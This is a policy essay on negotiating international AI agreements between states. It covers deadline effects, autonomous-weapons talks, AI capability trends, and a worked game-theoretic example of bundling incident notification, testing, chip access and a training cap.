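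Setting a separate threshold for each part of the treaty would be more practical. Incident reporting is useful even among a handful of states and could begin with five. Mutual recognition of tests could begin with ten. A cap on training should wait for both the United States and China, because neither would obey it alone and restraint by other states would not make up for theirs. The treaty should also let the states that have ratified it vote, after perhaps three years, to apply among themselves any part not yet in force. The test-ban treaty, which has no such clause, opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

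## Setting deadlines that hold

The 44 states named in the test-ban treaty have no date by which they must ratify it, so each can wait for the others indefinitely. Negotiators set deadlines to end this kind of waiting. A deadline penalizes delay, but it also pushes agreement to the last moment and can leave the parties without a deal.

### Why deals come at the end

In Rubinstein's model, each round of delay removes a little of the surplus. A deadline instead removes all of it at once, on a set date. Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, a guide for negotiators, also distinguishes the two. Missing a final deadline hurts every party, whereas delay may hurt mostly one side.

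In the earlier example, a testing rule was worth 10 to government A and cost developer B 6. Suppose the talks end at midnight and neither side loses anything by waiting until then. If A waits until 11:59 to offer B 6.1, B must choose between gaining 0.1 and gaining nothing. Each side therefore wants to make the last offer, so serious offers arrive late, and some arrive too late for the two sides to reach a deal.

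Pride is another reason negotiators wait. In a 1993 model by Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann, a party that rejects an offer cannot later accept a worse one, so both sides hold out until the deadline. A president who has publicly refused some terms would likewise find it hard to accept worse ones later.

Deals also commonly cluster near deadlines outside the laboratory. In one sample of American civil lawsuits, 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day itself, according to *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003). In earlier experiments, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) varied the conditions of bargaining. Gneezy and colleagues report that these changes affected the rush of deals near the end far less than other features of the outcome, such as who got what.

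An experiment tested which side a deadline helps. A proposer offered another player a share of 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each. After a refusal, the proposer had to raise the offer or walk away, which left both with nothing. If people care only about money, raising the offer always beats walking away, so the proposer should end up with one token. A time limit reverses this prediction, because the proposer can wait until the last second and then offer one token.

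| Condition | Average accepted offer, out of 25 | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.3 | 87% |
| Three minutes | 11.5 | 80% |
| One minute | 10.5 | 78% |

The time limit moved the split in the predicted direction, but much less than the theory implies, and it made failure more common. The player making the offers benefited most from the limit when they could turn to a second person after failing with the first. In that case, the average accepted offer was 8.5 tokens with a three-minute limit and 10.6 without one. A government that could sign a similar deal with someone else therefore has more to gain from a deadline than one with only one possible partner.

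### When the time is too short

At Bilkent University in Turkey, pairs of students exchanged offers and messages on a computer to divide a sum of money, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. One partner had done better in a quiz and could point to an earlier two-thirds share, while the other could ask for half. With ten minutes to agree, about 4 per cent of pairs failed (4 of 89). The failure rate was 31 per cent with 90 seconds (22 of 70) and 38 per cent with 45 seconds.

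Pairs with ten minutes struck 41 per cent of their deals in the last minute, while pairs with 90 seconds struck 73 per cent of theirs in the last nine seconds. The pairs with 90 seconds still exchanged about five offers on average, so they had not simply run out of time to type. The quiz winner's share of the money barely changed, at 59 per cent in the long version and 60 per cent in the short one. A tight deadline seemed to do most harm when the opening demands were far apart, though the evidence was not conclusive.

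A 1998 review by Stuhlmacher and colleagues, however, found that in most experiments people conceded more when time was short. Both results can be true, because people may concede faster but still not fast enough to reach a deal. The United States and China start far apart on computing limits, so a short deadline would probably prevent an agreement and benefit no one. A short deadline is much safer for a list of reportable incidents.

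### Telling the other side when time runs out

Negotiators usually think they should hide a deadline, especially if they are weak. In one model that supports this view, two sides divide a fixed sum and each knows only its own deadline. Any reasonable offer signals that the sender is running out of time, so both wait, and the side whose deadline comes first concedes everything.

Experiments with people support the opposite advice. In *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, negotiators did better when they revealed their deadlines, whether their alternatives to a deal were good or bad. Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, attributes the mistake of keeping deadlines secret to short-sighted prediction. People think about how the deadline affects them and forget that the talks end for the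 other side too. An opponent who doesn't know the deadline concedes slowly, and time runs out.

The advice to announce a deadline applies only if the date ends the talks for both sides. Suppose a developer needs legal certainty before it pays for a data centre in June. The government can still pass its law in July, so missing the June date would hurt the developer but wouldn't end the talks. Announcing that date might just encourage the government to wait.

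Everyone in Congress knows the deadline, because bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, including the shutdown bill that Lieu wants to pass this year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect two days earlier, so companies that want a federal override of state laws have a reason to hurry. Democrats have less reason to hurry because they are about to control both chambers. But waiting would not let them write the law alone, because they will lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

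### Dates that arrive by themselves

Some deadlines, such as the expiry of a law or a truce, take effect unless somebody acts. Others are only dates that somebody has announced. A negotiator can tell them apart by asking what would happen when the date passed if nobody acted, and who would have to agree to prevent it.

| Deadline | What happens if nobody acts | Who could move it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
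| End of Britain's transition out of the EU, 31 December 2020 | Tariffs on trade with the EU | After June 2020, nobody without a new treaty | Trade deal on 24 December |
| Expiry of the New START nuclear treaty, 5 February 2021 | Limits on long-range weapons end | The United States and Russia, once | Extended on 3 February |
| End of the interim nuclear deal with Iran, 20 July 2014 | Interim limits and sanctions relief end | The negotiating governments | Moved repeatedly; final deal on 14 July 2015 |
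| EU duties for high-risk AI, August 2026 | The duties apply | The European Parliament and member states | Postponed six days before |
| Agreed AI red lines, end of 2026 | Nothing | Nobody needs to | No agreement by early December |

Britain's departure from the European Union shows how much the power to move a deadline matters. The two sides postponed the original departure date of 29 March 2019 three times. The transition that followed could also have been extended, but the British Parliament forbade ministers to use that option, which lapsed at the end of June 2020. The transition ended on schedule on 31 December 2020. The two sides reached a deal only a week before, and British legislators passed the necessary law in a single day, with almost no time to read an agreement of more than a thousand pages.

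The AI Act's deadline was set in law, but the bodies that wrote the law could also change it. How firm an automatic deadline is therefore depends on how hard the procedure makes it to change. A government that has let three of its own deadlines slip will also struggle to convince anyone that it will keep the fourth.

A deadline can hold and still produce no deal. In 2011 the US Congress gave a committee until 23 November to agree on reducing the deficit, and scheduled automatic spending cuts, which both parties disliked, in case it failed. The committee failed, and the cuts began in March 2013 after a two-month delay. Each party had preferred the cuts to the other's terms.

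Deadlines sometimes work in peace talks. In Northern Ireland, the chairman, George Mitchell, set a deadline of midnight on 9 April 1998, and the parties reached the Good Friday Agreement the following afternoon. They had been talking for almost two years. Mitchell had chosen the date to leave time for a referendum in May, before the summer marches that often brought violence. In the Darfur talks of 2006, African Union mediators gave the parties a complete draft on 25 April and five days to accept it. The mediators extended the deadline twice. One rebel faction signed on 5 May, but two others refused, and the war went on. Two cases can't establish a rule, but in Belfast it helped that Mitchell had reasons for the date and that the parties already knew most of the text.

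### Autonomous weapons: a mandate that ran out

Governments have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said that Secretary-General António Guterres had sought a binding instrument by the end of 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes that date only as a deadline for starting negotiations.

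Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening those negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could block the proposal. Some formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections. Delegates spent the final night arguing over a handful of words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

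The parties agreed that the experts should "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. This goes slightly further than drafting elements. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The diplomat's remark suggests that the deadline put the most pressure on the states that wanted rules. If the conference had agreed on nothing, they would have lost their forum, while the states that opposed rules would have lost very little. The supporters therefore accepted an extension on weak terms. Another two-year deadline will have the same effect in 2028 unless the opponents have more to lose from failure.

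The campaign to ban anti-personnel landmines set a deadline that held. In May 1996 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one, and 122 did, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Reluctant states could not delay the signing because the treaty did not need their consent.

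Some observers now want a similar process for autonomous weapons, Reuters reports. According to the Red Cross, 163 states supported an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations, though voting for a resolution commits a state to little. If these states announced now that they would open a treaty for signature in late 2028, with or without consensus in Geneva, opponents would have to choose between helping to write the rules and letting others write them. A treaty without the main arms producers would restrain few of the most advanced weapons, but it might still affect what those producers can sell and to whom.

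The Geneva conference ended a few hours after Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions. The United States was therefore endorsing the principle while resisting a binding version of it in Geneva.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the annual gathering of leaders at the UN, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce those limits effectively. Their examples included AI controlling nuclear weapons and AI systems copying themselves without permission.

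Governments that ignore the call will face no penalty on 1 January 2027, because the signatories cannot impose one and no government had accepted the date. Guterres's date for autonomous weapons had the same weakness, and he leaves office at the end of the year. Journalists and legislators can still cite such dates publicly to show how long governments have delayed, but this use is modest and becomes less effective with repetition.

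The 22 political leaders who called for mandatory testing in September 2026 could set a much stronger deadline by naming the date their markets would close to untested models. They would need to pass the necessary laws first and make postponement difficult, or companies would remember the AI Act's delays and wait.

### How far AI moves during a negotiation

Brazil's ambassador in Geneva, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to CNA. For general AI models, the pace of technology can be roughly measured. METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated the recent doubling time at roughly four months, though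 the institute used a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time.

If the length of task that AI models can do doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold (2⁶) over a two-year negotiation. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold (2^(24/7)). If models could do 16-hour tasks when the talks opened, by the end they would be doing tasks of about 1,000 hours on the faster estimate, or half a working year for one person, and about 170 hours on the slower one, or a month's work. The table applies the same calculation to negotiations of known length.

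| Negotiation | Months | Growth at a doubling every 4 months | Growth at a doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaty, from untying the package to signing | 9 | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| New mandate on autonomous weapons | 24 | 64 times | 11 times |
| Ozone, from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol | 30 | 180 times | 20 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 | 860 times | 48 times |

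These figures should be read with caution. A model that succeeds half the time is much less useful than a reliable one. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear goals and answers that a computer can check, so the horizon may be a poor guide to messy work and no guide to how well a drone finds its target. Few of the tasks are long, and METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set. The latest part of the trend is therefore the least certain. The trend could also slow if money or computing power ran short. A four-month doubling would multiply the horizon by about 3 million over the seven years that Kyoto took to enter into force, which is too extreme an extrapolation to plan on.

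A longer horizon also does not necessarily mean greater danger, and some rules cover only whether a company reports an accident. But even the slower estimate implies that a model at the end of a two-year negotiation would differ substantially from the one delegates had in mind at the start. For example, the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add a chapter on such models during the negotiations.

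### Which rules can wait

The Act's added chapter presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can change the threshold. Thresholds like this go out of date even during negotiations. If computing needs fall by two-thirds a year, as assumed earlier, a limit proposed on the first day would have to be cut to a ninth after two years of talks.

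A rule based on a procedure, such as a duty to let an outside evaluator test every new frontier model or to report an incident within 72 hours, loses much less value during negotiations than a rule with a fixed number, so its deadline can be later. Suppose the chance of agreement is 40 per cent with six months to negotiate, 60 per cent with a year and 75 per cent with two years. Suppose also that either rule would be worth 10 if it took effect today, and that the rule with a fixed number loses half its value for each year of delay while the one based on a procedure loses a tenth.

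| Time allowed | Expected value of a fixed number | Expected value of a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| One year | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Two years | 1.9 | 6.1 |

The inputs are invented, but the ranking depends only on numerical limits going out of date faster than testing procedures. The parties should allow about a year to negotiate a computing limit, and can allow two for testing procedures. If they negotiate both on one schedule, the limit will be out of date by the time the slower talks finish. They could instead leave the number blank until the rest is ready, or put it in an annex that they can change by vote, as the parties to the ozone treaty did with their cuts.

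Tests also go out of date. METR's current tasks can no longer measure the strongest models reliably, so a treaty that named them in 2025 would already need amending. A treaty is safer if it specifies who chooses the tests, how often they must replace them and what happens if a model fails. But this gives whoever chooses them a great deal of power, and governments will fight over who gets that role. Inspectors can also compare a number written into a treaty with a measurement, however imperfect, whereas two governments can argue for years about whether a test was adequate.

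The parties can write a default limit into the treaty and give an expert panel one year to replace it. If the panel cannot agree, the limit falls by two-thirds, and it falls again each year until the panel agrees. Because these cuts are automatic, a government that wants a looser limit cannot get one by stalling.

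## A worked negotiation: one package, single issues and stages compared

Bundling, splitting, sequencing and risk affect one another, so this section follows one small negotiation through all of them. The case and its payoffs are invented. State A leads in AI, state B is catching up, and D stands for the developers in both countries, treated as one party. Each party gets a payoff of 0 if there is no deal. All three must agree to any deal, and they cannot pay one another in cash.

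| Issue | A | B | D | Reason for the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | 2 | 1 | 1 | Everyone is safer if warnings arrive quickly |
| Shared testing before release | 4 | −2 | −1 | A learns about B's models; B exposes secrets; developers lose time |
| Chip access for B | −9 | 7 | 3 | B gains computing power that A would rather deny it; developers sell and use more chips |
| Cap on training runs | 4 | −2 | −1 | A fears a race less; B fears being held back; developers lose freedom |

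A party's payoff from several issues is the sum of its payoffs from each. The four issues are worth 7 in total, and notification accounts for 4 of that.

Real talks give some support for the signs of these payoffs, but not for their sizes. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". The shared testing in the example also goes further than the exchange of good practice that Treasury Secretary Bessent expects from the real dialogue.

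### Fifteen possible deals, two of which pass

Four issues can make 15 different deals. Testing and the cap have the same payoffs, so some rows of the table cover two deals.

| Deal | A | B | D | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notification alone** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **Nobody** |
| Testing alone, or the cap alone | 4 | −2 | −1 | B and D |
| Chips alone | −9 | 7 | 3 | A |
| Notification with testing, or with the cap | 6 | −1 | 0 | B |
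| Notification and chips | −7 | 8 | 4 | A |
| Testing and the cap | 8 | −4 | −2 | B and D |
| Chips with testing, or with the cap | −5 | 5 | 2 | A |
| Notification, testing and the cap | 10 | −3 | −1 | B and D |
| Notification and chips, with testing or the cap | −3 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Testing, chips and the cap | −1 | 3 | 1 | A |
| **All four** | **1** | **4** | **2** | **Nobody** |

If the parties judge each issue on its own, they agree only on notification and together gain 4 of a possible 7. Half-sized packages do no better. A loses 9 on chips and gains only 8 from testing and the cap together, so the exchange is worthwhile for A only if it also includes the 2 from notification.

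D never blocks a deal by itself, because B also loses from every deal that hurts D. A government that could impose rules on developers without their consent would therefore get the same two deals.

### Why A would sign the first item and stop

Every party would be better off with either notification alone or the full package than with no deal, but A prefers notification alone, while B and D prefer the package. A gets 2 from notification and 1 from the package, while B gets 1 and 4, and D gets 1 and 2. A therefore has a reason to propose notification first, sign it and stop there. The other three issues are then worth −1 to A, 3 to B and 1 to D, and A will refuse them because it already has the notification agreement, which was its only reason to accept them.

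B can see this coming and refuse to sign the notification agreement until A accepts everything, as India did with the WTO's customs agreement. Notification alone is worth 1 to B and the whole package is worth 4, so B should hold out if it thinks A is more than 25 per cent likely to give in. For D, the threshold is 50 per cent. If A believes B's threat, it should give in, because the package is worth 1 to A and no deal is worth nothing. But A may doubt the threat, since carrying it out would lose B a deal it likes.

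In practice, the United States and China may already have reached the first of these outcomes. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the two countries' relationship can accommodate. A leading state that wanted little beyond notification would be content with those results.

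A cash payment from B to A for full chip access would solve the problem. Any payment between 1 and 3 would leave both better off from the remaining three issues, and the parties would get the whole 7. Governments rarely pay each other directly for treaty obligations, but they can do something similar. The United States charges a 25 per cent tariff on H200 chips that enter the country before going on to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If buyers or sellers in the example paid such a tariff, part of the gain from chip sales would go to A's treasury.

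### Selling only part of the chips

So far A has had to grant chip access in full or refuse it. Now suppose A can grant any share *x*, and the payoffs from access are proportional to *x*. If notification is already signed, the other three issues are together worth 8 − 9*x* to A, 7*x* − 4 to B and 3*x* − 2 to D.

| Share of full chip access | A | B | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | D refuses |
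| 70% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Passes |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Passes |
| 90% | −0.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | A refuses |
| 100% | −1 | 3 | 1 | A refuses |

Any share between about 67 and 89 per cent is acceptable to all three, so the parties can sign notification now and the rest later. At 80 per cent, the two stages together give A 2.8, B 2.6 and D 1.4. The total falls slightly, from 7 to 6.8, because chips are worth more to B and D than A loses by supplying them. In exchange, A no longer has a reason to stop after the first stage.

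In the models of Fatima and colleagues, package deals were better for both sides, and the agents could divide every issue. A was reluctant earlier because it could not divide the package. It preferred notification alone to a package it had to take whole, but it prefers a package with 80 per cent of the chips to notification alone.

The order of the talks still affects how much chip access B gets. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, sets chip access at almost exactly 80 per cent if notification is already in force. If the parties settle all four issues at once, the same rule gives B about 87 per cent. A's payoff falls from 2.8 to about 2.2, and B's rises from 2.6 to about 3.1, because A gains most from notification and so has the most to lose while it is still at stake. B should therefore want to discuss everything together even when it knows that stages would also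 succeed. Acharya and Ortner's idea of settling part of an issue and keeping the rest to trade could help, for example if A and B brought notification into force for a trial year and left its renewal to the later talks.

Chip access can be divided by quantity, quality, location and time. The American licensing rule of January 2026 limited H200 shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, and it required checks on buyers, as Financial Express reports. Washington allows sales of the H200 and the weaker H20 to vetted Chinese companies but bars the stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each Chinese buyer's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to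 stay outside the mainland. Trump suggested in November that Washington might permit Blackwell sales after two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

Payoffs probably do not change in proportion to any of these measures. B's first 10,000 chips may be worth much more to it than its last 10,000, while the harm to A may be small until B has enough chips to train a frontier model. A partial grant would then be an even better bargain than it appears in the table. It could also be a worse one, if B cares only about the best chips and A will sell only older ones.

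### A cap that nobody can check

Suppose next that inspectors cannot tell whether B is obeying the cap, so A values it at 0. The full package, with all the chips, is now worth −3 to A, so A refuses it. Dropping the cap alone would still leave A with a loss of 3. A now gets less in return for the chips, so it will accept a deal only if it gives fewer of them.

If the parties drop the cap and A grants 40 per cent of chip access, A gains 2.4, B 1.8 and D 1.2 from the three remaining issues. Each does better than with notification alone. The parties can also reach this deal in stages, because any share between 33 and 44 per cent makes testing and chips acceptable after they sign notification. The total gain is 5.4, which is 1.6 less than with the full package.

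In practice, most caps will be neither perfectly verifiable nor worthless. D loses 1 from the cap and would need another third of full chip access to make up for it. That extra access would also more than cover B's loss of 2, but it would cost A 3. The cap therefore belongs in the deal only if A values it at 3 or more, which is three-quarters of its value to A when inspectors can check it fully. If A values it at 2, all three would do better to leave it out and exchange less chip access for testing.

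The level of the cap affects how much of its value survives. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can mostly detect data centres with the power of 10,000 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips, but cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The ceilings they list from existing proposals range from 10²⁴ operations per training run, in the draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to 10²⁷ in two others. According to the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 16 H100s need about a week for 10²² operations. At that speed, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would take about a day to pass a ceiling of 10²⁴, 11 days to pass 10²⁵ and three years to pass 10²⁷.

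A state that proposes the strictest cap may thus be proposing the one that is easiest to break in secret. A looser cap is easier to enforce but restrains fewer dangerous models, and fewer still as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the estimate of what outsiders can detect rests on a single piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

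### A likely small deal or an uncertain large one

The comparison has so far assumed that any deal acceptable to all three parties goes through. Suppose instead that a deal on notification alone has a 90 per cent chance of success. Its expected total value is then 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. The full package is worth 7 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it needs more than a 51 per cent chance of success to be the better choice. If its four issues are equally difficult and succeed or fail independently, each needs a chance of about 85 per cent.

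No party bargains on behalf of the total, however. Each compares its own payoffs, so they disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

| | Full package, all the chips | Full package, 80% of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| A prefers the package if its chance is above | Never | 64% |
| B prefers it above | 23% | 35% |
| D prefers it above | 45% | 64% |
| The total favours it above | 51% | 53% |

With all the chips in the package, A prefers notification even if the package is certain to succeed, while B would try for the package at a one-in-four chance. An adviser who recommends trying for the package because it has a 55 per cent chance is right about the total but will persuade only B and D. Reducing the chips to 80 per cent makes it possible for A to agree, but it makes D more cautious because D loses some of its sales.

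The package needs an even higher chance of agreement to beat negotiating in stages. Suppose the parties sign notification first and then have an even chance of settling the rest at 80 per cent of the chips, which adds 2.8. The expected total is 3.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.8, or about 4.9. To beat that, the package of all four issues with the same share of chips needs a chance of about 71 per cent. If signing notification removes all the pressure to continue, the second stage never happens and the package needs only a 53 per cent chance.

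A failed package may still leave the parties with something. If they could rescue notification half the time after the package failed, the package would need about a 60 per cent chance of success instead of 71. Negotiators who pursue the package can easily improve their odds by agreeing at the start to sign notification separately if the rest is not settled by a certain date. But A, which likes notification alone, would then have less reason to avoid a collapse, so the fallback should be a narrower version that A likes less.

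### Questions for a real negotiation

Nobody will have exact payoffs for a real case, but rough answers to a few questions will often show which part of the example the case resembles.

- What does each party get if the talks fail, and can anyone change that?
- Which party would be happiest with the easiest item alone?
- Once that item is in force, would every party still gain from the rest?
- Can the parties divide the most expensive concession by quantity, quality, place or date?
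- How much of a rule's value remains if inspectors can check only part of it, and is that more than the other side would charge for accepting it?
- Who else has to act before each promise is kept?

The first question matters because the example fixed the value of no deal at 0. Suppose A threatens to tighten its controls if B refuses the second stage, which would lower B's payoff by 2 and D's by 1. The smallest share of chips that B and D would accept then falls from 67 per cent to 33 per cent. If B could in turn lower A's payoff by 1, for example by stopping exports of critical minerals, A would accept a deal on the remaining issues even if it had to grant full chip access. Threats on both sides widen the range of possible deals, but they also leave everyone worse off if talks fail.

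Washington and Beijing can both make such threats. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, as saying after the Shenzhen summit that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". If she is right, the temporary halt to new controls suggested earlier would be worth something to Beijing even without new chip sales.

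The last question applies even to the easiest item. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. In mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Notification at this stage may be worth much less than the 4 in the example.

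Chip access depends on even more people. A government can license a sale, but it cannot easily make a company ship the goods or make the other government admit them. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping its licensed H200-generation chips to China. It gave no reason and left the chips out of its sales forecast. At the time, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express, because Beijing restricts imports to encourage Chinese chipmakers. If A had promised this access in return for testing, B could fairly have complained that Nvidia had stopped shipping, and A could fairly have replied that B was blocking imports.

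### Cheating, changing payoffs and politics at home

The example assumes that the parties keep their promises. Suppose A delivers 80 per cent of the chips at once and B then ignores both testing and the cap. A ends with −5.2, counting notification, which is worse than if it had never negotiated, while B gets 6.6 instead of 2.6. To agree to the second stage on these terms, A would need to be 90 per cent sure that B would comply. If A delivered 67 per cent of the chips, the least that D will accept, it would need to be only 75 per cent sure. A distrustful leader should therefore try to negotiate a smaller share of chips as well as better inspections.

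Delivering the chips in instalments reduces the amount at risk but does not remove the temptation to cheat. If A ships 20 per cent each quarter for a year, B each time receives chips worth 1.4 and spends 1 on complying. After the last shipment, B has no reason to spend the final 1 on compliance. If B has to comply before each shipment, A can save 1.8 by withholding the last one. Rented computing that continues for as long as B complies has no last instalment, so it avoids this problem.

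Payoffs also change during negotiations, and chip access may lose value for B as it builds its own chips. In the example, chip access is worth 7 to B. Once that value falls below 4.5, no share that A would accept would get B to agree to testing and the cap. Rented access may lose value more slowly. When Washington restricted it in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express.

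Adding up the payoffs issue by issue is also a simplification, because issues interact. Chips are less dangerous to A if a working cap limits what B can train on them. Suppose that, with a verified cap in force, A loses only 7 by granting chip access and B gains 6. The full package then gives A 3, B 3 and D 2. A prefers this to notification alone, and the second stage passes even with all the chips. Figueroa's *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) studies two parties trading two assets and gives each party three values, one for each asset and one for both together. For four issues, the same approach needs 15 values per party instead of four. No government will work all of them out, but negotiators should at least ask about the pair that interacts most, here chips and the cap.

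The three parties know one another's payoffs, which real parties do not. Jackson and colleagues showed that knowing the total payoff can be enough to reach agreement if the parties make offers on bundles of issues, though in laboratory experiments some people who knew the total held out for too much.

Domestic politics in A could also undo the deal. Suppose A's government puts the cost of full chip access at 9, but the legislator whose vote decides ratification puts it at 10. That legislator will accept giving access to no more than 80 per cent of the chips. If the legislator puts the cost above 12, no share will satisfy both the legislature and D, and the second stage fails although all three negotiators want it. In the United States, the midterm elections have made this kind of failure more likely. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump's room to deliver what he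 promised "has declined after the midterms".

The president's own payoffs may also differ from A's. According to VOA, Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. A leader who dislikes limits on domestic developers would assign the cap a negative payoff even if inspectors could check it perfectly, and the parties would have to drop it.

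Treating all developers as one party hides a further conflict. In the example, D gains 3 from chip access, but this could combine a gain of 5 for B's developers with a loss of 2 for A's, who would face stronger rivals. If the two groups split the losses from testing and the cap equally, B's developers gain 3 and A's lose 2.6 from the second stage at 80 per cent of the chips. A's developers have no vote on the treaty, but they can lobby the legislators who do. A's government could try to win their support with a domestic concession, such as a single national standard in place of state laws, which would add a fifth issue to the package.
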